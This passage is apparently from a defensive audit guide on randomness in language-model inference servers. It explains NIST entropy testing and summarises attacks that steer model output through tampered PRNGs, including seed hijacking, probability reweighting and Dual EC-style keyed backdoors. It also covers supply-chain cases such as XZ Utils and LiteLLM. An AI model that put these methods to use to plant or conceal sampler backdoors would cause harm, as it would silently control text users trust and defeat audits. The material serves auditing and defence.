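Part A is in force as Revision 1. NIST announced a second revision in *Random Number Generation Using DRBGs* and invited comments until November 4, 2025. ICMC's conference listing *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026) describes that revision as still under way in April 2026. Part B dates from January 2018. NIST (2025) lists two numerical errors in it, neither of which affects the tests described below. Part C, NIST's *Recommendation for RBG Constructions* (2025), appeared in final form in September 2025 and completed the series.

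Part C distinguishes four constructions: a generator seeded once from outside, one with its own entropy source for occasional reseeding, one that draws on fresh entropy for all its output, and one seeded by another generator in a chain. An inference server usually resembles the chain, with the operating system's generator seeding the engine's. But none of the PRNGs in the earlier table of engine defaults is on NIST's approved list, so buying a validated entropy source does not make the whole path compliant.

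NIST SP 800-22 contains 15 statistical tests for streams of random bits. NIST (2022) decided in April 2022 to revise it. The tests check only for deviations from uniform, independent bits, so a pass cannot establish that the bits are unpredictable, although vendors and researchers often cite one as proof of quality.

### Min-entropy

An auditor needs a measure of how hard a seed is to guess. NIST's *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, the official title of Part B, uses min-entropy:

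H = −log₂ p_max

Here p_max is the probability of the most likely value. The best single guess is that value, which is correct with probability 2^(−H).

Min-entropy is stricter than the average surprisal used for text in the previous section. Suppose a faulty device returns 0 half the time and otherwise a uniformly random 32-bit number. The average surprisal is about 17 bits, but the min-entropy is only 1 bit, because an attacker who always guesses 0 is right half the time.

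vLLM's default seed of 0 has zero min-entropy for an attacker who knows the software. A llama.cpp seed has at most 32 bits of min-entropy, however good its source. If an engine takes its seed from a microsecond clock and the attacker knows the second in which the server started, only a million seeds are possible, so the min-entropy is at most 20 bits.

### Testing the raw noise

In NIST's model, an entropy source has a noise source, such as a fluctuating current that the hardware turns into bits, and usually a conditioning function that removes bias from those bits. The tests have to run on the raw bits, before conditioning. If the noise source fails and delivers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, a cryptographic hash of each number still looks random, so an auditor who can see only the hashed output will find nothing wrong.

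To validate a source, a laboratory collects at least one million raw samples and estimates their min-entropy. It compares this with the developer's own estimate, which must rest on an analysis of the physics, and takes the lower of the two as the initial estimate. The laboratory then restarts the source 1,000 times, collecting 1,000 samples after each restart, and estimates the min-entropy again, both along each run and across the runs. Validation fails if either new estimate is less than half the initial one.

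Restarting a source can reveal a fault that one long recording would miss, because the source might produce a convincing sequence but repeat it after every restart. Inference services can have a similar fault because operators start many copies of a server from one stored image. An auditor can restart a server repeatedly, record the first seed each time and look for duplicates. Among 1,000 random 32-bit seeds, the chance of any duplicate is only about 1 in 8,600.

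NIST requires health tests once the source is operating. These tests run on at least 1,024 samples at start-up and then continuously. Two continuous tests are enough for approval.

The repetition count test raises an alarm if the same value appears C times in a row. For a source with min-entropy H per sample, a run of C equal values has a probability of at most 2^(−H(C−1)), because the first value can be anything and each repeat has a probability of at most 2^(−H). If the acceptable false-alarm rate is α, the cutoff is

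C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(α) / H⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) and H = 0.5, the cutoff is 1 + 20/0.5 = 41. A binary source with H = 0.5 may produce its more common bit 70.7% of the time, so long runs are normal, and only a run of 41 is rare enough to indicate a fault.

The adaptive proportion test catches a value that becomes too common without repeating in an unbroken run. It takes one sample and counts how often the same value occurs in a window that starts with that sample. The window holds 1,024 samples for a binary source and 512 for any other. The cutoff is the smallest count that a working source would reach with a probability of at most α. These are the cutoffs for a non-binary source with α = 2⁻²⁰:

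| Min-entropy per sample | Repetition cutoff | Most common value, expected count in 512 | Proportion cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 362 | 410 |
| 1 | 21 | 256 | 311 |
| 2 | 11 | 128 | 177 |
| 4 | 6 | 32 | 62 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 13 |

Both tests are weak by design. A binary source that alternates between 0 and 1 has no entropy, yet it passes both. It never produces the same value twice in a row, and each value appears 512 times per window, well below the cutoff of 589 for a source with 1 bit of entropy per sample. A device that repeatedly counts from 0 to 255 also passes. NIST therefore expects developers to add tests for the failures they know their hardware can have.

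A partial loss of entropy can also go unnoticed for a long time. In an example from NIST, a source assessed at 8 bits of entropy per sample deteriorates to 4 bits, and a repetition test with a cutoff of 6 would need about a million samples to raise an alarm. The source may keep delivering output until then, so some poor seeds can already be in use when the alarm is raised.

The weakness comes from the need to avoid false alarms. In NIST slides from 2023, Kelsey explains that a test run on millions of bits must have a very low false-alarm rate, so it detects only gross failures. He advises building a source that delivers more entropy than the application needs and setting the alarm at the level needed. Hill, in *The SP800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs*, notes that developers may instead base the cutoffs on the entropy the source appears to have, which usually makes the tests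 more sensitive. If a source appears to deliver 1 bit per sample but its developer claims only 0.5, using the apparent figure lowers the repetition cutoff from 41 to 21. An auditor should ask which figure the developer used.

An auditor should also be suspicious if supposedly raw noise passes all the statistical tests in NIST SP 800-22. According to NIST, most working noise sources would almost always fail these tests, because raw physical noise is biased and its samples depend on each other. If the noise passes, the device has probably conditioned it already, or an algorithm generated the numbers.

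### From noise to seed

Conditioning cannot create entropy. For an approved hash function with an n-bit output and a much longer input, NIST's formula for the output's min-entropy reduces to approximately

h_out = −log₂(2^(−n) + 2^(−h_in))

where h_in is the min-entropy of the input. A 256-bit seed computed from noise with only 40 bits of entropy still has only 40 bits, although it looks like any other 256-bit number. With 256 bits going in, the formula credits 255 coming out, and with 320 going in, the loss is negligible. The single missing bit has no practical importance for a sampler, but it matters for certification, because NIST speaks of full entropy only if each output bit carries at least 1 − 2⁻³² bits.

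After the conditioning step, the auditor has to trace the seed into the engine and note every place where it is shortened. An operating system may supply 256 high-quality random bits, but if the engine stores the seed as a 32-bit integer, only 32 bits remain.

Reseeding limits the damage if someone learns the PRNG's internal state, because a fresh seed makes later draws unpredictable again. Revision 1 of Part A recommends adding new randomness as often as practical, according to R&D World. The amount added at one time matters as much as the frequency. Suppose an attacker knows the state and can see output after every reseeding. If the server adds 128 bits at once, the attacker faces 2¹²⁸ possibilities. If it adds 8 bits on each of 16 occasions, the attacker can recover the new state each time by trying at most 256 values, which takes at most 4,096 guesses in total even though the server has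 added the same 128 bits.

To confirm that the sampler uses this seed, the auditor can set up a test copy of the server and replace the entropy source's output with a known value. The auditor then computes the seed and the first draws that should follow, works out which tokens those draws should produce, and compares them with the server's output. If the tokens match, and still match when the test is repeated with a different value that should change them, the path from the entropy source to the sampler works as documented. If changing the value has no effect, the sampler gets its numbers from somewhere else. The prompt must allow more than one likely next token, because a token with a probability near 1 will be selected on almost any draw.

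On a vLLM server with default settings, this check would show that the entropy source does not affect the sampler's seed, so a laboratory's certification of the source would not make the draws any less predictable. The check covers only the copy under test, and tampered code could behave normally there and differently in production.

### How much data a biased generator needs

The tests on raw noise do not examine the PRNG. An auditor can test its output for bias, but a bias too small for the usual tests to detect can still do harm. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) demonstrated this on an image classifier in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*.

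They attacked randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many copies of an image with random noise added to each. The more consistently the classifier gives one answer, the larger the certified radius, which is the amount of change to the image that should leave the answer the same. If σ is the strength of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer and p_B an upper bound on that of the runner-up, the radius is

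R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula holds only if the noise really follows a normal distribution.

Dahiya and colleagues modified PCG64, NumPy's default PRNG, in three ways. NumPy converts each 64-bit number into a normally distributed one, using 8 bits to choose a region of the curve, 1 bit for the sign and 55 for the position within the region. Each modification altered one of these groups. They ran the experiment on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image for the certification.

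| Bits altered | Largest overstatement of the radius | Images overstated more than 1.5 times | Passes of the frequency test, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, strongest version | 81 times | 28% | 0 |
| Sign, mildest version | 18 times | 9% | 299 |
| Region, strongest version | 41 times | 26% | 0 |
| Region, mildest version | 6 times | 7% | 309 |
| Position, strongest version | 2.1 times | 4% | 0 |

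The factor of 81 highlighted in the abstract is the maximum across all images, and an image whose true radius was close to zero could produce it. The share of images whose radius was overstated by a factor of more than 1.5 is a better measure of the harm.

The abstract also says that NIST's tests fail to detect the attack, but in the paper's results some of them detect it on long enough streams. A sound generator should pass each test in SP 800-22 at least 980 times in 1,000. On streams of one million bits, the frequency, cumulative-sums and runs tests detected every version of the attack. The two mildest versions went undetected only on streams of up to about 100,000 bits. NIST's recommended minimum for these three tests is 100 bits, so an auditor could follow the recommendation and still miss the tampering.

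The frequency test detects small biases more easily in longer streams because the expected result grows with the square root of the number of bits, N. The test divides the difference between the numbers of ones and zeros by √N and fails the stream if the result is above 2.58 or below −2.58. If tampering turns a 1 into a 0 in one of every ten 64-bit numbers, the expected result is 2 × 0.1 × (N/64) / √N, or 0.0031√N. For 100,000 bits that is about 1, and the stream passes 94% of the time. For a million bits it is 3.1, and the stream passes 29% of the time, close to the pass rate for the mildest sign-bit version.

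Dahiya and colleagues also tested the noise after its conversion to a normal distribution. With 5,000 samples and a threshold of 0.01, the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for normality, detected the mildest sign-bit version (p = 0.0000023) but not the mildest region version (p = 0.045). They recommend testing the distribution that the application uses. For a language model, that would mean testing the uniform numbers in the inverse transform or the exponential numbers in vLLM's method, in the number format that the sampler reads.

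The test program needs checking too. In the same study, the Mersenne Twister failed the frequency test all 1,000 times, which is implausible for a generator whose outputs are spread so evenly. The program may have padded the generator's 32-bit numbers with zeros to make 64-bit ones. PCG64 is also described in the study as a NIST-certified secure generator, but it is not among the mechanisms in SP 800-90A.

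Later work is closer to language models. In *Seed Hijacking*, You and colleagues present their work as an extension of this attack to text generation, and Alich and colleagues attack Philox, the generator that PyTorch uses on GPUs. Dahiya and colleagues point out that the full NIST suite takes hours, so an operator cannot run it continuously on a busy server, and the later work does not solve this problem.

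### Why no test finds a keyed substitute

Statistical tests can detect a biased generator if they have enough data, but they can't feasibly detect a well-made substitute with a secret key. Suppose someone replaces a noise source with a strong cipher that encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on under a key they know. The numbers pass both health tests and SP 800-22, and any efficient test that could tell them from random numbers would also break the cipher. An auditor who reads the code can still find the key, or at least see that a cipher has replaced the physical source.

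A tampered generator can encrypt its internal state with a public key and output the result as its random numbers. If the encryption scheme's ciphertexts look random, so do these numbers. The holder of the private key can decrypt one output, learn the state and compute every later output. The code contains only the public key, so an auditor who has read every line still cannot predict the numbers. As long as such encryption is secure, better statistical tests will not find all generators of this kind.

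Dual EC, once a NIST-approved PRNG, had the structure for such a backdoor. Its specification fixes two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but finding the number from the result is infeasible. From a state s, the generator computes sQ, outputs most of the digits of its x-coordinate, and takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next state. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d with P = dQ. That person can reconstruct sQ from the output by trying the few missing bits, and multiply it by d:

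d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

The result gives the next state and therefore all later output. The points look the same whether or not anyone knows d.

According to Dahiya and colleagues, the US National Security Agency (NSA) pushed to include the Dual EC algorithm in a standard whose first draft appeared in 2004. Researchers had raised concerns by 2005, but RSA still made it the default in its BSAFE cryptography library. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described an NSA programme, Bullrun, to weaken encryption standards covertly. NIST advised against using Dual EC after the press reports of September 2013, and removed it from the draft of the revised standard in April 2014 (NIST, 2014).

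Researchers found statistical flaws in Dual EC's output because it kept too many digits of each x-coordinate. A version that dropped more digits would have done better in statistical tests and could still have had the backdoor. The useful question for an auditor was where P and Q came from, and it applies to any unexplained constant in a generator.

NIST requires the developer of a physical source to document where the unpredictability comes from and to give the laboratory access to the raw noise. These requirements make a keyed substitute harder to hide, but a dishonest manufacturer could write false documentation and build a device that simulates noise with the expected bias.

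A backdoor like the one in Dual EC would be hard to use from a language model's text alone, because recovering the generator's state requires nearly all the digits of an output, and a token reveals only the interval in which its draw fell. The codes by Christ and Gunn avoid this problem because the key holder can decode a signal from noisy, partial evidence.

### The quantum generator defence

Both attack papers from May 2026 propose replacing the PRNG with a quantum random number generator, a device that measures a quantum process whose outcome nobody can predict. *Seed Hijacking* (You et al.) tested a card that measures fluctuations of light in a vacuum. The attack produced the attacker's chosen text in 100 of 100 trials with the compromised PRNG and in none with numbers from the card.

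The experiment did not compare the quantum device with an ordinary, untampered PRNG, so it does not show what the device contributed. Switching to the device also removed the compromised function from the sampling path, which is enough to explain why the forced text disappeared. The text would almost certainly have disappeared with an ordinary PRNG too, because an untampered sampler produces a given phrase of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, only once in 100,000 attempts on average.

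A quantum random-number card offers no protection if the attacker controls the function that passes its numbers to the sampler, because that function can return other numbers instead. You et al. reject cryptographically secure PRNGs as a defence on similar grounds, since an attacker who has replaced the random-number module can return any value, whatever algorithm should have produced it. They argue that tampering with a quantum card or its driver is harder than altering a software library. That is true, but the card's numbers also pass through a software library before they reach the sampler, and an attacker could replace them there.

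Some of the paper's supporting claims are also doubtful. The main text puts the attack's success rate with the card at about 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary, but the appendix correctly gives it as the token's natural probability. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, a quantum sampler picks "yes" 60% of the time. As evidence of the card's quality, the paper reports that it passed SP 800-22 and that a uniformity test on a million numbers gave p > 0.99. A keyed generator substituted for the card would pass the same tests. A truly random source gives a p-value that high only one time in a hundred, so a careful auditor would repeat the measurement.

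The median time per token rose only 0.6% compared with the PRNG, from 12.58 to 12.65 milliseconds, and the mean rose 3.1%. The slowest 5% of tokens took at least 21.3 milliseconds, a threshold 59.4% higher than with the PRNG. You et al. attribute the delays to reading from disk, because the sampler took its numbers from a 400 MB file of 50 million stored numbers rather than directly from the card.

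Storing the quantum numbers in a pool weakens the defence, because anyone who can read the file knows the coming draws and anyone who can write to it can replace them. The sampler loops through the file while another process refills it, so if the refilling stops unnoticed, the sampler could reuse old numbers. An auditor should check the file's permissions and confirm that the software deletes each number after use and stops when the pool is empty.

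The capacity figures are based on one random number per token. At 5,000 tokens per second, the pool lasts nearly three hours. vLLM's exponential form uses one number for every vocabulary entry, so with 100,000 entries the same pool would last 500 tokens. The card delivers 600 million bits per second, or 9.4 million 64-bit numbers, enough for about 94 tokens per second across all customers. An operator would have to change the sampler or use the card only to seed a PRNG.

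In the second paper, *Blind PRNG Hijacking*, You and colleagues tested the defence against altered probabilities. Switching to quantum random numbers lowered the watermark's z-score from 55.61 to 21.65, close to its normal value of about 22.7. They conclude that the defence fully neutralises the attack.

The frequency of the target words contradicts this. Their share fell from 0.615 to 0.370, but in text without an attack it was 0.221. You et al. attribute the remaining share to the natural frequency of financial vocabulary, but they measured that frequency as 0.221. Even if the 2,000 tokens carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the gap between 0.370 and 0.221 would be 3.6 standard errors. Most likely, the reweighting code kept boosting the target words, and the sampler then used the quantum numbers to draw faithfully from the altered distribution. You et al. concede that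 an attacker can still inject this code.

Contrary to what You et al. argue, an attacker who has the key can still match the boost to the watermark's green list, because the sampler's random numbers play no part in that list. The quantum device did not replace the watermark's own keyed generator either, since the z-score would then have fallen to about zero.

The paper interprets the green share of 0.460 as a return to the random value of 0.50. If half the vocabulary were green, a share of 0.460 over 2,000 tokens would give a z-score of −3.6. If a quarter were green, the z-score would be 21.7, which matches the reported score and fits the other evidence that the experiment used a quarter. The figure therefore shows that the watermark is working, but not whether the attack has stopped.

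| Tampering | Clean code reads the quantum source | Compromised code handles the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable generator | Prevented, if nobody can read stored numbers | Not prevented |
| Selected seed | No seed to select, but an operator can discard an answer and draw again | Not prevented |
| Steered draw | Prevented | Not prevented |
| Altered probabilities | Not prevented | Not prevented |

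A secure PRNG with a long secret seed from the operating system gives practically the same protection in the first column as a purely quantum sampler, without special hardware. An auditor can also use the seed later to recompute the answer, whereas a quantum sampler would have to record every draw.

### Combining several sources

An operator who does not fully trust any one source can combine several, usually with XOR, which outputs 1 where two strings of bits differ and 0 where they agree. If one string is uniformly random and independent of the other, the result is uniformly random too, even if an attacker wrote the other string. Each of the attacker's bits either keeps or flips the corresponding random bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases.

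XOR also reduces bias. If two independent sources each produce a 1 with probability 0.6, their XOR is 1 with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so the bias shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02. For draws between 0 and 1, an engine can add the two sources' numbers and keep only the fractional part. For example, 0.62 from an untampered source and 0.75 from a suspect one add up to 1.37, which becomes 0.37.

The guarantee depends on the sources being independent. A source XORed with itself gives only zeros, and two devices that share a power supply or a design fault may be less independent than they seem. NIST counts several copies of the same physical noise source as one. It lets developers feed additional sources into the conditioning function but credits them with no entropy, because their joint entropy is hard to estimate.

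A malicious source can also destroy independence by waiting to read the honest contribution before giving its own, which lets it choose the result. Suppose the honest source supplies 1011 and the malicious source wants 0110. It contributes 1101, because the XOR of 1011 and 1101 is 0110. Each malicious contribution still looks random when examined alone, because it is the XOR of an honest random string and the target.

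Hashing the contributions together makes this harder but does not prevent it. Whoever controls the last source can no longer calculate the needed contribution directly, but can try several and keep the one that gives the best result for them. Fixing 10 bits of the final seed takes about 1,000 attempts, which a processor finishes in a fraction of a second. Influencing a single token takes far fewer, as in the earlier example of an operator who tries ten seeds.

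To prevent this, every source has to commit to its contribution before it can read the others, for example by publishing a hash of it. Separate machines can do this, but sources inside one server process share its memory, where a compromised library may be able to read each contribution as it arrives. The same library could also replace the combined number before it reaches the sampler, so an operator who combines sources still has to check the code that delivers the result.

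## Checking the code before it runs: signatures and reproducible builds

Steering draws or altering probabilities requires code that an honest server would not contain. An operator can look for that code before starting the engine by checking where each file came from. A signature proves who released a file. Build provenance, a signed record of the build, proves where the build ran and what source it used. A reproducible build proves that independent builders get the same bits from the same source.

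All three checks apply to files, so they don't detect an operator who runs legitimate code with a seed they picked. They also don't show whether the source code is harmless.

### Signatures

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly this file. But the signature is still valid if the publisher unknowingly signs a tampered file, and a thief who has the private key can make valid signatures for any file.

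A hash without a signature proves less. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository of Python packages, lists a hash next to every file. If an attacker uploads a malicious file, PyPI lists that file's hash, and the download will match it. A hash that the operator recorded earlier is more useful, because it will expose any later replacement of the file.

Publishers used to sign Python packages with long-lived PGP keys. PyPI dropped those signatures and in November 2024 announced a replacement that uses Sigstore, a signing service that works with short-lived keys (PyPI, 2024). Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that a certificate ties a temporary key to an identity, such as a particular automated workflow in a particular GitHub repository. The workflow uses the key to sign a statement that contains the package's name, hash and origin. Nobody has to store the key for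 years, so a thief has much less to steal.

PyPI calls these signed statements attestations. They are unrelated to hardware attestation, in which a machine reports what software it has loaded.

### Build provenance

The usual standard for provenance is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). A provenance record states who built the package, by what process and from what main input, normally a repository and a commit (one saved version of the source). SLSA's *Build* defines three levels of protection:

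| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

Level 1 doesn't protect against an attacker, who can write a false record. Level 2 is still vulnerable because a project's build script runs on the platform and might be able to reach the signing key. Level 3 prevents this unless the attacker can break into the platform.

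PyPI accepts both SLSA provenance, which traces a package to its source, and a simpler publish attestation. According to PyPI's *Attestation internals*, the publish attestation identifies only the Trusted Publisher, the automated workflow that PyPI allows to upload the project's releases. That workflow could upload a file built on another machine, so the publish attestation doesn't show where the file was built.

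Provenance protects users only if someone compares it with what they expected. In an example from SLSA, an attacker asks the build platform to build a modified copy of a project's source. The platform accurately records that the code did not come from the official repository, and the user has to notice this and reject the package. A lock file, which lists the exact packages an installation needs, can store the expected publisher. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, on snarky.ca, recommends that software compare the stored publisher with the one listed on PyPI, and that people reviewing an update look for publisher details that have changed or disappeared.

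### Reproducible builds

Compiling the same source twice often produces two different files. The compiler may write the date or a directory name into the output, or process files in a different order, and a newer compiler version may generate different instructions. Even one changed byte changes the hash, so a project has to keep the build environment the same and remove these variations before a hash mismatch can count as evidence of tampering.

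When a build is reproducible, outsiders with the source code can rebuild each release and publish their hashes. To avoid detection, an attacker who controls the official build server would also have to compromise every independent builder, because a single honest one would produce a mismatch. The mismatch does not reveal which builder is at fault, but it gives the operator a reason to wait before running the release.

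### One changed library, four entry points

Suppose an inference server uses an open-source random-number library. The genuine source compiles to a file whose hash begins with 3f, and an attacker's version compiles to a file whose hash begins with b8. The project's build platform signs each release and its provenance, and two outside groups rebuild each release from the public repository. The server's operator keeps a separate list of every installed file's hash.

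| Where the change enters | Signature | Provenance | Independent rebuild | Check of installed files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source repository | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Build server | No alarm | No alarm if the attacker controls the platform | Alarm | No alarm |
| Package index | Alarm, unless the attacker has the signing key | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Installed machine | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

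If the attacker changes the source, everyone who builds it gets b8. The signature is valid and the provenance correctly points to the official repository, so only someone who reads the code can find the change. SLSA lists a case in which an attacker broke into the PHP project's source server and added two malicious commits. Version 1.2 of SLSA has a separate track for protecting source code, but a well-protected repository can still contain a harmful change that its reviewers approved.

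If the attacker changes the code on the build server, the repository stays clean. The server signs the altered build, whose hash is b8, and an attacker who controls the platform can make the provenance look normal. The outside groups build from the clean repository and get 3f, so the mismatch exposes the change. The SolarWinds attackers worked this way, using an implant on the build platform to add malicious code during each build. In the Webmin case, the build infrastructure used source files that did not match the repository. SLSA notes that a compliant build server would have recorded the files it actually used.

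An attacker who steals only an upload password can put b8 on the package index but cannot get a provenance record from the official workflow, so the record is missing or lists the wrong publisher. When the outside groups try to rebuild the package independently, they also either get a different hash or find that the repository has no matching release.

If an intruder edits the installed library on the server, checking the downloaded package's signature again will not reveal the change, because the package is still genuine. The operator has to compare the installed files with a list of hashes stored on another machine, since an intruder who can edit the library can usually edit a local list too.

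The example contradicts part of a claim in *Blind PRNG Hijacking*. The paper states that code signing and reproducible builds can detect tampering after deployment but cannot stop a compromised library from passing if the backdoor is "present at build time". This is true if the backdoor is in the source code, and it is true of any signature made by the compromised build server. It is false if only the builder makes the change, provided that others rebuild the library and the operator waits for their results. The paper uses the claim to argue for quantum hardware, but that hardware would not remove malicious source code either.

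The attack by You and colleagues would stand out to someone reviewing the source code of a random-number library, because it needs the token probabilities, a list of target words and a boost factor, none of which an untampered PRNG uses. The same code would stand out less in a sampler, which changes probabilities for legitimate reasons. A predictable generator is harder to spot, since a fixed seed may be the only change.

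### XZ Utils: a release that differed from its repository

XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools found on most Linux systems. On 29 March 2024, Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor. The backdoor affected the program that handles remote logins, although that program does not use XZ directly. Debian and several other distributions had modified the login program to work with systemd, the software that starts and manages services, and systemd's library loaded the XZ library, liblzma.

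The attacker had hidden most of the malicious code in the public repository, disguised as two compressed test files, but nothing in the repository activated it. It was activated by a line in a build script, and that line appeared only in the release archives, which the maintainers had published separately. GitHub's own source archives, apparently generated straight from the repository, did not contain the line.

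During a build, the trigger ran a hidden script, which extracted the malicious code from the test files and changed the build instructions to include it. The script did this only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package on a 64-bit Intel-compatible Linux system with particular build tools, so a researcher who compiled the same archive by hand would have got a clean library. In the login program, the backdoor replaced a function that checks cryptographic keys. Freund had not finished analysing it when he published, but thought it probably let an attacker gain access or run commands without logging in.

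Most of the usual checks would have passed. In *Re*, posted the same day in the thread Freund had started, Liguori (2024) inferred that the attacker had access to the project's signing key, in which case a valid signature would not have shown that the release was safe. Someone reviewing the repository would have seen two test files full of unreadable data, which is normal for a compression program. Two Debian builders who started from the release archive could have produced identical libraries, both containing the backdoor.

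Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra line. But release archives often contain generated build files that the repository lacks, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious. An auditor would have had to trace the build script to its original project and find that the line was missing there too. Rebuilding from the repository would also have produced a clean library. If a hosted platform had been required to make every archive directly from the repository, the attacker would have had to put the trigger where reviewers could see it.

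Freund found the backdoor because of its side effects. Remote logins on his Debian test systems were using too much processor time, and a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, was also reporting problems in liblzma. He recorded the processor's execution with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two recordings diverged. This was difficult because the backdoor stayed inactive under some debugging tools and when certain environment variables were set. By then the attacker had changed the code in version 5.6.1 to stop the Valgrind errors. Few distributions had adopted either version, and most of those had done so only in pre-release editions.

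Reading an inference server's repository is likewise not enough if the operator installs something else. An auditor should build the server from the repository, or compare every file in the release with the repository, and should ask what each unexplained binary file is for.

### LiteLLM: a malicious upload to the package index

LiteLLM is a Python library that routes requests to different language-model providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers used a stolen PyPI token to publish version 1.82.7 and, 13 minutes later, 1.82.8, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, links the theft to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* reports that researchers at Endor Labs and JFrog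 found the malicious code only in the PyPI packages, not in the GitHub repository.

The attack therefore matches the package-index row of the table. Comparing the package with the repository would have exposed it, as would an independent rebuild. Missing provenance would have been a warning only if LiteLLM's earlier releases had included it. Operators who had pinned an older version and its hash in a lock file would not have installed either malicious release.

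The code stole credentials, and none of these accounts mentions tampering with random numbers. But version 1.82.8 delivered it by a method that could also reach a sampler. The package included a .pth file, which Python processes every time it starts, even if the program never uses LiteLLM. If an operator had installed LiteLLM in the same Python environment as vLLM, the file would also have run inside the vLLM server. Code running there could replace PyTorch's random-number functions in memory without changing the hash of any PyTorch file on disk.

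Researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack 69 minutes after the first upload because a mistake in the malware made its .pth file start processes that multiplied until their machine crashed. This discovery and that of the XZ Utils backdoor both began with a malfunction, not with a check of the package before installation. A small, well-tested change to a sampler might cause no malfunction.

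### When the compiler is the problem

Independent builders offer little protection if they all use the same tampered compiler. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson described a compiler with two hidden functions. When it compiles the login program, it adds a backdoor. When it compiles its own source code, it adds both hidden functions to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the source, because each new compiler inherits the functions from the old one.

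The same trick would work on a random-number library. The source code of both the library and the compiler would be clean, yet every builder who used the tampered compiler would get the same predictable generator, and the hashes of their builds would match.

Compiling the library with another compiler and comparing the two files does not solve the problem, because honest compilers also translate the same source into different instructions. David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, tests the compiler instead. It requires the suspect compiler's source code and a second, unrelated compiler:

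1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler whose instructions differ from the suspect's, but which should behave in the same way.
2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result of step 2, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler is an untampered build that its developers made by compiling its source with itself, the two files must be identical, because both came from the same source and the compilers that produced them follow the same rules. If the suspect contains hidden functions, the file from step 2 lacks them, so the two files differ.

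The second compiler only has to be free of a trap that would add the same hidden functions to the compiler being checked. Builds must also be reproducible, because a date recorded in the output would cause a mismatch. A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read that source.

### What inference software adds

Inference servers include closed components that outsiders cannot rebuild. To speed up calculations, PyTorch uses NVIDIA's cuDNN and Intel's MKL, which the manufacturers supply as compiled files. Two people who build PyTorch will include the same closed files and get matching results without learning what those files contain. The last stage of NVIDIA's compiler, which produces the instructions for the GPU, is also closed, so an outside auditor can't apply diverse double-compiling to it. The operator has to rely on the manufacturer's signature.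 Most of this code has nothing to do with sampling, but a library in the same process may still be able to change the PRNG's state.

Some of the code does not exist until the server starts. For example, vLLM can use PyTorch's torch.compile to generate GPU programs, known as kernels. No publisher can sign the compiled code in advance, because it depends on the model, the GPU and the settings, so the auditor has to check the software that generates it. Servers also often save compiled kernels on disk to start faster next time, and these files do not appear in any package's list of hashes. An operator can delete them before an audited start and restrict who may write to the directory where they are saved.

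In Python, any code in a process can replace a function after it has been loaded. A plugin could, for example, replace the function that returns random numbers with its own version. This changes no files, so checks before start-up would not detect it, and a measurement made when the code is loaded would also miss a later replacement. Monitoring tools and plugins replace functions for legitimate reasons, so finding a replacement does not prove tampering. Before start-up, the auditor can at least list every package, plugin and .pth file in the environment, remove those the server does not need, and treat the rest as part of the sampler.

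Someone can weaken the randomness by changing the settings, without changing the code. For example, changing vLLM's seed from a secret value back to 0 leaves all the code signatures valid. The operator can keep the configuration in a repository, sign it and compare it with the settings on the running server. This would expose a change by an intruder but not one by a dishonest operator, who can sign any configuration.

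An auditor who has read the source in the local directory may still be running compiled code that came from elsewhere, even if the software is described as "built from source". vLLM's build documentation describes an option that downloads a ready-made package and extracts its compiled parts instead of compiling them locally. The user can also point the installer to any other package location, and that setting overrides all the others. The build log and the installer's environment variables show whether this happened.

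### PyTorch and vLLM releases

Neither PyTorch nor vLLM provides provenance for these recent releases on PyPI:

| | PyTorch 2.15.0 | vLLM 0.29.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Files on PyPI | 28 compiled packages, no source archive | 2 compiled packages and a source archive |
| Hashes | Yes | Yes |
| Provenance | None | None |
| Upload through Trusted Publishing | No | No |

An operator who downloads these files from PyPI can confirm that they match PyPI's copies, but PyPI provides no signed evidence of who built them or from what source. If an attacker stole an upload token and published a malicious version, the missing provenance would not look unusual, because the genuine releases have none either. PyTorch also distributes software through its own website and Docker Hub, and an operator who installs from either has to check those files separately.

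Large compiled packages can have provenance records. ONNX, which maintains a common file format for machine-learning models, publishes Sigstore attestations for its releases. Users can verify that the project's own build system built and published a file, and find the signature in a public log. vLLM might need to do more than change its settings to publish attestations, because it builds its packages on a service called Buildkite and PyPI accepts Trusted Publishing only from certain services.

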